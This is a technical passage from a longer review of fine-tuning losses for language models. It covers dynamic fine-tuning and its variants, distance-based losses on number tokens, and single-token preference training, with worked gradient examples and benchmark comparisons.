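The right-hand side is an average over answers the model might sample. That makes it a policy gradient, the kind of update that reinforcement learning uses, in which each sampled answer's direction gets multiplied by a reward. The reward here is 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for anything else, and the factor 1/π inflates it when the copy was improbable. Wu and colleagues blame this factor for unstable training and overfitting. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by the probability again, token by token:

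$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here p_t is the probability of the reference token, and sg ("stop gradient") means that the software treats the factor as a constant. In the general loss, w_t = p_t. The method, called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), changes one line of code so that training raises the probability of each reference token instead of its logarithm.

The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with SFT. The factor 1/π exactly offsets how rarely the model would sample the reference, and SFT never samples from the model. The gradient on the logits doesn't explode either, because its size on the reference token is 1 − p, which can't exceed 1. With DFT it becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero for tokens with very low probability. The derivation also applies to whole answers, not single tokens. When Wu and colleagues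 weighted whole answers by their probability, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 15.9%. Weighting single tokens gave 31.6%, but the derivation doesn't explain that improvement.

DFT works on mathematics. The team trained five models on 100,000 worked problems from a public collection, NuminaMath-CoT, and averaged accuracy over five harder benchmarks with 16 sampled answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. Training that model on solutions from a better source narrowed the gap between the two methods, with averages of 29.2% for SFT and 38.2% for DFT.

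In the 1,000-token answer, the gradients under DFT add up to 7.9 for the near-certain tokens, 41.8 for the wording (probability 0.3) and 0.16 for the sign (probability 0.2). DFT reduces the sign's share of the total gradient from 0.54% to 0.32%.

How much this slows the correction depends on how wrong the model is. In the earlier case, where only plus and minus compete and each visit moves their logits by a tenth of the derivative, a minus that starts at a probability of 0.2 overtakes the plus after 11 visits under SFT and about 33 under DFT. From 0.01, it takes 28 visits under SFT and about 540 under DFT. The optimizer Adam would make up for much of the difference, since DFT also shrinks the total gradient to about a third. With that adjustment, the DFT figures become 11 and 180. DFT therefore delays the correction little when the model only leans towards the wrong token, but a confident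 mistake takes much longer to correct.

### What the opposite methods have in common

A low probability can mean that the model is making a mistake, or only that the reference text chose one of several good words. In the example, 199 tokens are of the second, harmless kind and one is of the first. DFT cuts the wording's total gradient by 70%, and a perfect mask cuts it to zero. The two methods treat the sign in opposite ways, but both stop the model from training mostly on someone else's phrasing, whose effect doesn't average out on a small dataset.

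Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". They point out that DFT does the opposite of focal loss, an older method from image recognition that multiplies each loss by (1 − p)^γ to emphasize hard cases. In their view, the main danger used to be learning too little from the data, but for large models it is now memorizing too much.

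Focal loss with γ = 1, and the weight treated as a constant, would raise the sign's share only from 0.54% to 0.65%, because the wording tokens are nearly as improbable as the sign and gain almost as much weight. Any weight that depends smoothly on probability alone will be similar for tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3.

Experiments also suggest that raising the weight of unlikely tokens, so that errors get more of the loss, can produce a worse model. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several weightings in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, including OverTone, which gives more weight to tokens the model mispredicts. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, OverTone scored 21.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B against 23.4% for SFT, and 16.6% against 25.1% on Qwen3-8B.

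### How dynamic fine-tuning narrows a model's choices

DFT's weights come from the model in training, so they change as it learns. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, work out where this leads. Suppose a fraction q(v) of the training texts continue a given context with token v. If each round of training fits the weighted data completely, then

$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto q(v)\,p_k(v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,q(v)^k$$

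Say that 60% of solutions open with "Expand" and 40% with "Open", and that the model starts at even odds. SFT stops at 60%. Under DFT the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, and after ten rounds "Expand" has a probability of 98%. In the limit, all the probability goes to the most common token. A real training step covers only a small part of a round, so the sharpening is slower than the formula suggests, but it has the same direction. With two candidates, the expected push on the first one's logit is

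$$(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$$

where q is its share of the data. This is zero only at an even split or when the model is already certain. SFT's expected push is q − p, which vanishes as soon as the model matches the data.

Sharpening is harmless where only one token is correct, but it would be a mistake in the parity task, where the model should continue its working. Only 40% of the relevant training answers do so, so DFT would push the model further towards stopping.

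Experiments support this analysis. In those by Hu and colleagues, DFT quickly raised the probability of the top-ranked token and moved the model further from its starting point than the other methods. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DFT on medical questions and tracked the probabilities of the reference tokens in 64 held-out examples. The probabilities of tokens that were most likely under the original model soon approached 1, while those of tokens in the lowest fifth fell towards zero. The probability of a correct sign could also fall towards zero if it was low initially.

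Narrow choices also show up when a model gets several attempts. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.1% of the test problems at least once in 16 tries. It solved 55.5% after SFT and 53.9% after DFT, even though its average accuracy was higher after DFT (35.9%) than after SFT (23.5%).

*PriFT* fixes this by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. The weights and the target then stay fixed. The target is proportional to each option's share of the data times its probability under the original model. If the data and the original model both split 60 to 40 between two openings, the target is 69 to 31 rather than all or nothing. This change alone raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 39.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once from 53.9% to 68.6%. The copy has to be of the original model, because fine-tuning it on as few as 2,000 examples made it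 a noticeably worse source of weights. The method needs one extra pass through the data without any updates, and the developer can store the weights in advance.

However, a frozen weight is even less useful than DFT's for correcting a confident mistake. If the correct sign starts with a probability of 0.01, its weight stays at 0.01 however much the model learns. Without Adam's adjustment, the correction would take about 2,800 visits instead of 28. This method still beats DFT, which is further evidence that the gains don't come from correcting confident errors.

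### Telling a mistake from a synonym

Better weights need some information besides the probability of the reference token. Yu and colleagues use entropy. A low probability is unremarkable where the model is undecided among many words ("essentially", "basically", "roughly"), but suspicious where it was nearly sure of something else, such as a different digit. Their method, RankTuner, compares the rank R of the reference token among the model's choices with the rank to expect if one drew a token from the model's own distribution:

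$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{i} i\,p_{(i)}$$

Here p_(i) is the probability of the i-th most likely token. If the model gives the plus sign 0.8 and the minus 0.2, the expected rank is 1.2 but the minus is in second place. The model did worse than it should have, so the weight goes up. The multiplier is

$$2^{\,f(\mathbb{E}[R]) - f(R)}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}$$

For the minus sign, this multiplier is 1.19. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 2, so the formula as defined never strongly emphasizes any token. In training, the team uses an approximation based on probability and entropy, which can exceed 2 and gives the minus sign a multiplier of 1.76.

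For mathematics, the method then multiplies the result by p, as in DFT. It therefore still reduces the weight of suspicious tokens, but less than DFT does. In the example, the factor p lowers the sign's share from about 0.8% to 0.5%, slightly less than under ordinary SFT.

A more direct approach is to show the frozen copy the correct final answer. Hu's team call such material privileged information, because it is available in training but not when the model is in use. The copy reads the question together with the answer c and assigns each reference token a probability q_t, which becomes its weight. By Bayes' rule,

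$$q_t = p_t \times \frac{P(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(c \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The fraction is the success probability after the token divided by the success probability before it, so in principle this weight measures whether a token is decisive without requiring rollouts. In the algebra problem, the success probability is 0.95 after the minus sign and 0.10 after the plus sign. If the minus sign has a probability of 0.2, the success probability before it is 0.27, the fraction is 3.5, and the minus sign's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.70. A harmless synonym has a fraction near 1, so its weight stays close to its ordinary probability.

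Bayes' rule requires all these probabilities to come from one consistent distribution, but a network's probabilities need not be consistent in this way. Even with "x = −3" in its prompt, a model may fail to identify which sign leads to that answer. A model that could reliably work backwards from the answer would need the training less.

The next table shows the schemes applied to the 1,000-token answer at the start of training, assuming that each wording token was the first of five candidates whose probabilities were 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

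| Weighting | Weight of the sign | Weight of a wording token | Sign's share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 0.54% |
| DFT, or frozen probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32% |
| RankTuner, mathematics setting | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50% |
| Frozen copy that sees the answer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.1% |
| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| SPFT-SR | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Perfect mask | 1 | 0 | 100% |

PriFT-mass and SPFT-SR are variants from the two papers on frozen copies. PriFT-mass keeps a token only if it and the tokens no more likely than it together have at least half the probability. This rule always keeps the most likely token, but it discards a minus sign with probability 0.2 when a plus sign has probability 0.8. SPFT-SR keeps only tokens whose q_t is above the average for the answer. The average here is 0.85, so SPFT-SR drops even a sign with a weight of 0.70 and trains only on the near-certain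 tokens.

These two variants had the best average accuracy in several of their papers' main comparisons. PriFT-mass reached 40.7% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one point more than plain frozen probabilities. On Qwen3-8B-Base, Hu and colleagues report 49.7% for SPFT-SR, 48.6% for frozen probabilities without the answer and 47.8% with it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, including the answer raised accuracy from 38.7% to 42.7%. The benefit of including the answer is therefore uncertain, and methods that would ignore the sign do at least as well as the one that comes closest to finding it.

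Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, extend DFT by also weighting whole examples. An answer whose mean loss is one standard deviation above the batch average counts 37% as much as an average one. They report gains over DFT, but this weight barely changes when a single sign shifts the mean loss by a thousandth of a nat.

### When unlikely tokens carry the facts

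Lowering the weight of improbable tokens makes sense if the model has already learned the subject and only the phrasing is new. Wu and colleagues tested the opposite case with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT reinforces what a model has already learned, and they recommend SFT for teaching facts.

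Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, examined where improbable tokens occur in biomedical articles. They ran a 70-billion-parameter model over the text in windows of 256 tokens. Names of biomedical entities, such as genes, accounted for 12.5% of the improbable tokens scattered among tokens the model predicted confidently, and 60.9% of those in long unbroken runs. In an independent collection annotated by experts, the marked concepts accounted for 11.2% and 63.8% respectively. DFT lowers the weight of improbable tokens equally whether they are scattered or in runs.

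(They found no such contrast in NuminaMath-CoT, with 3.0% and 3.2%. But their software was looking for biomedical entities, so this says little about whether hard stretches of a proof contain important tokens.)

Their alternative divides each token's probability by the average in the surrounding window. A token with probability 0.10 gets a weight of 0.115 where the model is confident about the surrounding tokens and the average is 0.87, and 0.50 in a difficult passage where the average is 0.20. A second weight gives more influence to answers that contain a difficult passage. They tested 70-billion-parameter models on predicting whether a chemical raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the activity of a gene in cancer cells. Accuracy was 49% with DFT, 56% with SFT and 70% with the new method. They note that DFT's low score fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. However, models trained with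 DFT forgot less general knowledge than those trained with the other methods they compared.

The method would not help with the minus sign, because it treats an isolated improbable token among confident ones as noise. In the 1,000-token example, it leaves the sign with a share of 0.33%.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues partly supports the objection to DFT. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions using only half the tokens, selected by their probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Training on the less probable half gave an average accuracy of 35.7%, against 30.6% for the more probable half and 33.4% for all tokens. But weighting every token by its probability under the frozen model gave 35.8%, so even within one dataset the evidence doesn't clearly favour giving more weight to either probable or improbable tokens.

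Xie and colleagues observe that a weight w between 0 and 1 has the same effect on the gradient as replacing the one-hot target with a mixture, in which the reference token gets w and the model's current distribution gets the rest. When the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.2, DFT therefore trains towards 0.36, and when the probability is 0.01, it trains towards 0.02. Because the rest of the mixture is the model's own distribution, the model gets no information about which other tokens might be right.

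They replace the model's own distribution in the mixture with one that leans towards a stronger teacher model. If the teacher gives the minus sign a probability of 0.99 and the two models count equally, the target rises from 0.36 to 0.87. The sign then gets a strong correction, while a synonym doesn't, because the teacher would also spread probability across the alternatives. This method beat the others in all ten combinations of dataset and model tested, but it requires a teacher that predicts the right sign.

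### Where the results disagree

The effect of using DFT instead of SFT ranges from a gain of more than 13 points to a loss. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent. The test sets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Model and subject | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
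| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 21.0 | 23.5 | 35.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 23.4 | 34.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 48.3 | 52.8 | 53.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, programming | 51.8 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter model, biology | 40 | 56 | 49 |

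The first four rows involve the same model and the same five benchmarks, yet DFT's lead shrinks to two points in the fourth. Hu's team trained on a tenth as many examples as Wu's team and used a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of Wu's. The teams also sampled answers differently. Wu's team sampled from the full distribution at a temperature of 1.0, while Hu's team used a temperature of 0.7 and cut off the least likely tokens. Even before fine-tuning, the model scored 12 points higher with Hu's sampling settings.

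The last difference, temperature, may matter most. DFT sharpens the model's distribution, and so does a low temperature. At a temperature of 1.0, a model that gives the right sign a probability of 0.72 still writes a wrong one more than a quarter of the time. A sharpened model therefore has a large advantage, but one that lowering the temperature would also have provided. This doesn't prove that temperature explains the gap, because the learning rate and the amount of data also changed. Settling the question would require testing the same trained models at several temperatures.

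DFT's advantage over SFT doesn't seem to be due only to a poorly tuned baseline, since Wu's team tried four learning rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and DFT outperformed SFT at each. But SFT often leaves these models barely better than before, or worse. In Wang's experiments, it lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 29.9% to 23.2%. Much of the benefit of the weighted losses on such data comes from avoiding this damage.

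Ruan and colleagues found that DFT performed about as well as SFT on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but about two points better on Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo2-7B. They suggest that a model already gives high probabilities to solutions it wrote itself, so DFT's weights are all nearly equal. This explanation fits the Qwen2.5-7B solutions, where the average probability was about 0.90, but not Llama's, where the average was only about 0.53 and DFT still made no difference.

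Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can also change the ranking of fine-tuning methods. In Wang's experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 19.5 points from reinforcement learning after SFT, finishing at 42.7%, but only 3.3 points after DFT, finishing at 39.6%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, DFT stayed ahead of SFT, 35.2% to 32.2%. Starting from PriFT-mass gave the best average accuracy on both models, 47.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 39.0% for Qwen2.5-Math.

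## Losses that measure how far off a digit is

Weighting a token scales its loss but doesn't make that loss depend on how far off a wrong digit is. Cross-entropy treats digits as unordered labels. If the true digit is 2 and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the remaining 0.5 goes to 3 or to 9. Cross-entropy also ignores place value. If the correct answer is 352, writing 452 can have the same loss as writing 353, although the first error is a hundred times as large.

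### The Number Token Loss

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a second loss at every position where the reference token is a number. It uses only the probabilities of the number tokens, rescaled so that they sum to 1. With p̂_j for the rescaled probability of digit j and y for the true digit, its two main forms are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \Big(y - \sum_j j\,\hat p_j\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{WAS}} = \sum_j \hat p_j\,|y - j|$$

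The first squares the gap between the true digit and the average predicted digit. It can be zero for a bad prediction: if the true digit is 4 and the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the average is exactly 4. The second form is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to move the predicted probability onto the true digit, where work is probability times distance. It is zero only when all the probability is on the true digit. For a true digit of 2 with a probability of 0.5, the losses are:

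| Other half of the probability | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| on 3 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| on 9 | 0.69 | 12.25 | 3.5 |

Training minimizes the cross-entropy plus 0.3 times the number loss. The derivative of the Wasserstein form, which Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) give in *DEL*, is p̂_k(|y − k| − L_WAS) for the logit of digit k. If only two digits compete, a distance d apart, and the true one has probability p, the combined push on the true digit's logit has size

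$$(1-p)(1 + 0.3\,p\,d)$$

In this case the Number Token Loss weights the token by 1 + 0.3pd, where p is the probability of the correct digit and d is the rival digit's distance from it. At p = 0.5, the weight is 1.15 when the rival is one away and 2.05 when it is seven away. At p = 0.01, the weight is only 1.02 even when the rival is seven away, so a confident mistake gets almost no extra correction. Dynamic fine-tuning has a similar weakness.

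With more than two candidates, the number loss can briefly favour a wrong digit. Suppose the true digit is 2 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.1 to 2, 0.1 to 3 and 0.8 to 9. The combined gradient then raises the logit of 3 slightly, because 3 is much closer to 2 than 9 is. Zheng and colleagues show that this stops by the time the true digit's probability passes 8/9.

### Closer answers and correct answers

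Zausinger and colleagues first trained T5, a 220-million-parameter model from Google, on about 26 million synthetic mathematics questions. The Wasserstein form raised accuracy from 64% to 75% on new questions of the same kinds, and from 36.7% to 43.2% on harder ones. The squared form did slightly worse on both. On multiplication, the average relative error fell by 40% for IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.2, but by only 7% for the largest GPT-2. A 3-billion-parameter T5 improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K.

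In another of their experiments, a small T5 had to predict people's numerical ratings of how funny a joke was. The Number Token Loss cut the typical error from 2.01 to 1.81, about as low as that of a model with a dedicated numerical output, but the share of exactly correct predictions stayed at 30%. Getting closer is an improvement for a rating, but it would not help with an equation, where only the exact number is correct.

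Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, repeated the comparison on newer models. On GSM8K, the Number Token Loss raised scores by about one point on two small Qwen2.5 models but lowered them by 3.7 points on SmolLM3-3B and 7.6 on Llama-3-8B. The last two models have single tokens for numbers up to 999, so distances can run into the hundreds and outweigh the cross-entropy. This probably caused the drops, since Zausinger and colleagues had warned that large number tokens could destabilize training and recommended splitting numbers into digits.

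The two teams also disagree about the overhead. Zausinger's team found that it added 1% to the loss calculation and a negligible amount to the whole training step. In Zuo's tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a whole step took 11% longer, at 358 milliseconds instead of 322.

### Is it the distance that helps?

Adding any loss on digits gives them more weight in training, so some of the benefit of a distance-based loss might come from that extra weight. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Teaching Metric Distance to Discrete Autoregressive Language Models*. Their loss replaces the one-hot target with one that gives nearby digits some probability, and their control adds an ordinary cross-entropy over the digits with the same weight. They fine-tuned a vision model to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. Averaged over eight test sets, the distance-based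 loss raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.8%, while the control left it at about 88.6%.

Distance evidently mattered there, but the task suits a loss that measures distance unusually well. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one enough, so a box that was slightly off could still pass.

Zuo's team found less of an effect in mathematics. Their loss compares digits using a table of similarities, in which 3 resembles 4 more than 9, and in one experiment they shuffled the digits in that table. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K rose from 55.0% to 57.2% with the true table and to 56.2% with the shuffled one, so the shuffled table still gave more than half the gain. A vision model's score at reading the time from pictures of clocks rose from 46.4% to 68.6% with the true table and to 68.0% with the shuffled one. Most of that improvement can't come from the table's information about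 which digits are close.

### Reading the whole number

Distances between single digits can also mislead. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a true value of 0.98. The prediction 1.01 is off by only 0.03 but gets three digits wrong, whereas 1.98 is off by 1 and gets one digit wrong. Adding up the digit distances favors the less accurate prediction even more, with a total of 17 for 1.01 and 1 for 1.98.

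Their Numerical Token Integrity Loss keeps the digit distances but multiplies them by a place weight that grows by a factor of 1.2 from one digit to the next on its left. It then takes the model's top choice at each position (in a smoothed form that allows gradients), multiplies the digits by 100, 10, 1 and so on, and adds them up to a number X. Two further terms compare X with the true number Y:

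$$\frac{|X-Y|}{\max(X,Y)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{\max(X,Y)}{\min(X,Y)}$$

The first measures the relative error and the second the error in order of magnitude.

With the published settings, however, the loss still wrongly penalizes 1.01 more than 1.98 in its own example. Each whole-number term is multiplied by 0.2, so together they add about 0.01 for 1.01 and 0.24 for 1.98, far too little to offset digit distances of 17 and 1. Teacher forcing causes another problem. A model that would write 1.01 on its own predicts 1 as the first digit, but training then supplies "0." as the context for the next digit, where the model would presumably predict 9. The loss combines these predictions into a number like 1.99, which the model would never have written.

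The method still improved results in most of the experiments by Fei and colleagues. Four language models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters gained between 0.8 and 3.2 points on GSM8K. The vision model Yi-VL's score on reading clocks rose from 76.2% to 87.4%, and its average error fell from 57 minutes to 27. Zuo's team also found small gains on GSM8K, but the loss lowered accuracy on pure arithmetic in three of four models. The loss nearly tripled the time per training step, to 929 milliseconds.

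### Leaving the distance out

Zheng and colleagues drop distance altogether in their Digit Entropy Loss. They point out that digits in dates, addresses and serial numbers aren't quantities. They also found little numerical order in Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations of digits, where 0 is closer to 8 than to 1. This second argument is weak because those representations came from cross-entropy training, which doesn't reward numerical order.

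Their starting point is entropy, since a model should usually be certain about a digit. But minimizing entropy alone would reward certainty in any digit, including a wrong one. They therefore give each digit its own yes-or-no loss and weight it by the digit's probability:

$$L = u\sum_k \hat p_k\, b_k, \qquad b_k = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z_k) & \text{if } k = y \\ -\log(1-\sigma(z_k)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

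z_k is the digit's logit, σ is the same function as in DPO, and u is a place weight of 1 for units, 3 for tens, 5 for hundreds and so on. After the decimal point, the weight falls to 0.98 for tenths and 0.96 for hundredths, whereas true place value changes by a factor of ten at every step. Training adds this loss, multiplied by 0.01 or 0.1 depending on the model, to the cross-entropy.

The team fine-tuned five models on a large collection of worked mathematics. Average accuracies over seven benchmarks, in per cent, were:

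| Model | Cross-entropy | Number Token Loss | Chung's loss | Digit Entropy Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 45.2 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.6 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the distances back to the new loss lowered the average from 55.1% to 54.3%, and adding the place weights instead raised it to 55.4%. The differences are small, but this is better evidence for dropping distance than the argument about representations.

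It is less clear that better digits explain the gains. CodeLlama improved by more than nine points on each of two multiple-choice tests, where the final answer is a letter, but by only half a point on GSM8K, where it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to the computer. The place weights didn't obviously work as intended either. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.0% in the units place, but it fell from 66.4% to 64.9% in the thousands place and didn't change in the ten-thousands place. The errors in those last two places did get smaller on average. Few GSM8K answers are that long, so the figures for those places are rough.

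### A last digit, a first digit and a sign

Suppose the correct answer is −352, and at one position the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. The table shows the cross-entropy at that position and the extra term from each method, before the factor that scales it. (For Digit Entropy Loss, which depends on the logits themselves, the two logits are 2.0 and 2.4.)

| Model's answer | Off by | Cross-entropy | Number Token Loss | Fei's loss | Digit Entropy Loss |
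|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −353 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| −452 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 7.7 |
| 352 | 704 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Number Token Loss treats the first two errors alike, a limitation that Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge. Weighting digits by place distinguishes them. None of the three methods adds a penalty for a wrong sign, the largest error, because the extra terms apply only to digits and a minus sign has no numerical value. A wrong operator in the middle of a solution gets no extra penalty either.

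In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoid part of the problem by letting the model write the whole number and then rewarding it according to the squared error. If the true value is 100, then 101 earns a much higher reward than 200, though each differs from it by one token. A missing minus sign in the final number would also affect the reward. Their method beat token-level losses at predicting values from tables of data, where the aim is to be close.

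In the algebra problem, the wrong sign leads to x = −1 instead of x = −3, which is off by only 2 but still wrong. Zheng and colleagues show a similar failure, in which their model correctly set up the division of 74.75 by 0.25 but wrote 303 instead of 299. They concede that losses based on numerical distance help a model write numbers but don't teach it to calculate.

### Numbers against words

All three methods give digits a larger share of the gradient relative to the surrounding words, since they add a term only at digits. The size of the increase depends on how the loss is averaged. Zausinger's pseudo-code averages the number loss over the number tokens alone, while cross-entropy is normally averaged over all tokens. In a 1,000-token answer with 20 digits, this makes the extra term for each digit 50 times as large as it would be if the number loss were also averaged over all tokens. With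 200 digits, the factor is 5. A lone number in a long answer therefore gets the largest boost, which is roughly what is needed to counter dilution by the surrounding tokens.

The extra loss on digits doesn't seem to harm ordinary text. In a reading-comprehension test where numbers made up 1.5% of the answer tokens, Zausinger's team found no change in the scores. But the loss treats the minus sign in the algebra problem as ordinary text. The sign's gradient stays the same while the digits' gradients grow, so its share of the total gradient shrinks.

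## Preference training aimed at a single token

The extra losses on digits do not apply to the minus sign in the algebra problem. Ordinary cross-entropy does, but it lowers the probability of every other token without identifying which ones would make the answer wrong. A preference pair identifies one, because it contains the wrong token as well as the right one. But the usual pair consists of two whole answers, so the update is again spread across the decisive token and everything around it.

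### How two whole answers spread the signal

Take the correct algebra solution as the preferred answer and the one that ends in x = −1 as the rejected answer. Each has 40 tokens, and they differ in five places: the sign and four numbers that follow from it. DPO sums log-probability ratios over each whole answer, so the gradient for the pair is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}) - \sum_t \nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t})\Big]$$

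Here Δ is the preferred answer's gain minus the rejected answer's, and each token's probability depends on the text before it. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that the terms before the first differing token cancel exactly, because both answers have the same tokens after the same text. In the algebra pair, this removes the first eight tokens. Later tokens follow different text, so even the terms for identical ones such as "= 7" needn't cancel. The remaining 64 terms have the same factor in front, and only two of them concern the sign.

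Some of those terms lower the probability of correct tokens. After the faulty line 3 − 2x + 2 = 7, the next line begins with 5, which is correct arithmetic. DPO lowers the probability of both that 5 and the mistaken plus sign, because both are in the rejected answer.

Most pairs are less closely matched, because two solutions that a model samples independently usually diverge at an early word. The differences in wording then contribute to the gradient too. Suppose a developer pairs the earlier 1,000-token answer, where the minus had a probability of 0.2, with a wrong answer of the same make-up in which the plus had 0.8. The gradients on the logits of the written tokens have a combined size of 1.0 for the two signs and 294.6 for everything else. The signs' share is 0.34%, less than the 0.54% in supervised fine-tuning.

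As before, a token's small share of the training signal doesn't prevent the model from learning from it. Harmless words appear about equally often in right and wrong answers, so their effects on training should cancel over many pairs, while the incorrect plus sign appears mainly in wrong answers. But the valid 5 that follows it also appears mainly in wrong answers, so training on more pairs won't cancel its effect.

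*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of a reward going to the wrong token. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved a competition problem, although its initial probability of success was only 0.31. Partway through, it happened to write "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and its chance of success rose sharply. Later it wrote "a", which had a probability of 0.12, and its chance of success fell again. If this solution were used as the preferred answer, DPO would reinforce both tokens. The size of the push on the logit is 1 − p, or 0.69 for the helpful token and 0.88 for the harmful one. Many other tokens in the solution were much less probable than "negative" but didn't affect the result, so they would add only noise.

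### When the right answer loses probability too

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two answers' gains in log-probability, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable. If the right answer loses 5 nats and the wrong one loses 15, the difference grows by 10. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls this likelihood displacement and notes that recent work links it to pairs whose two answers are similar. Pal and colleagues had observed it in 2024, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) supports their observation with a theorem that an update may lower the preferred answer's probability when the answers are similar.

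A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a token that comes after the differing sign is the same in both solutions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99 after the correct sign and 0.95 after the wrong one. DPO pushes the token's logit up by 0.01 in the first context and down by 0.05 in the second. Because the two contexts differ by only one token, the network processes them in much the same way, and an update in one carries over to the other. If it carried over completely, the net push would be −0.04, and the token would lose probability even after the correct sign, where it is a correct continuation.

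*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured this kind of spillover. In a test with a single pair, one training step made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and hardly affected unrelated answers. But it also made lightly edited versions of the preferred answer more likely. The paper suggests that spillover between similar answers may cause displacement.

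*Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies the logarithm as another cause. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.010 to 0.011 adds 0.095 nats to the difference, while lowering the wrong answer's from 0.010 to 0.009 adds 0.105. This imbalance grows as the wrong answer's probability approaches zero, so lowering that probability can come to dominate training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which both probabilities go to zero.

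It's less clear how much harm displacement does. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on GSM8K, the log-probabilities of both correct and incorrect solutions fell, yet accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.6%. One correct solution can become less probable without harm if the probability goes to other correct solutions. On MATH500, however, the same model's accuracy fell from 16.8% to 15.4%.

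### One-token pairs in Phi-4

Abdin's team trained the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 partly on pairs of single tokens, leaving the rest of the answer out of the comparison. The team searches for a pivotal token, where the success probability changes sharply. The question and everything written before that token become the prompt. The preferred answer is a token that raises the success probability, and the rejected answer is one that lowers it. The team could take both from the rollouts it had already sampled to measure success.

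The arithmetic becomes much simpler, because both tokens follow the same text. The softmax divides both by the same total, so the difference between their log-probabilities is just the difference between their logits:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[(z_w - z_l) - (z_w^{\text{ref}} - z_l^{\text{ref}})]\big)$$

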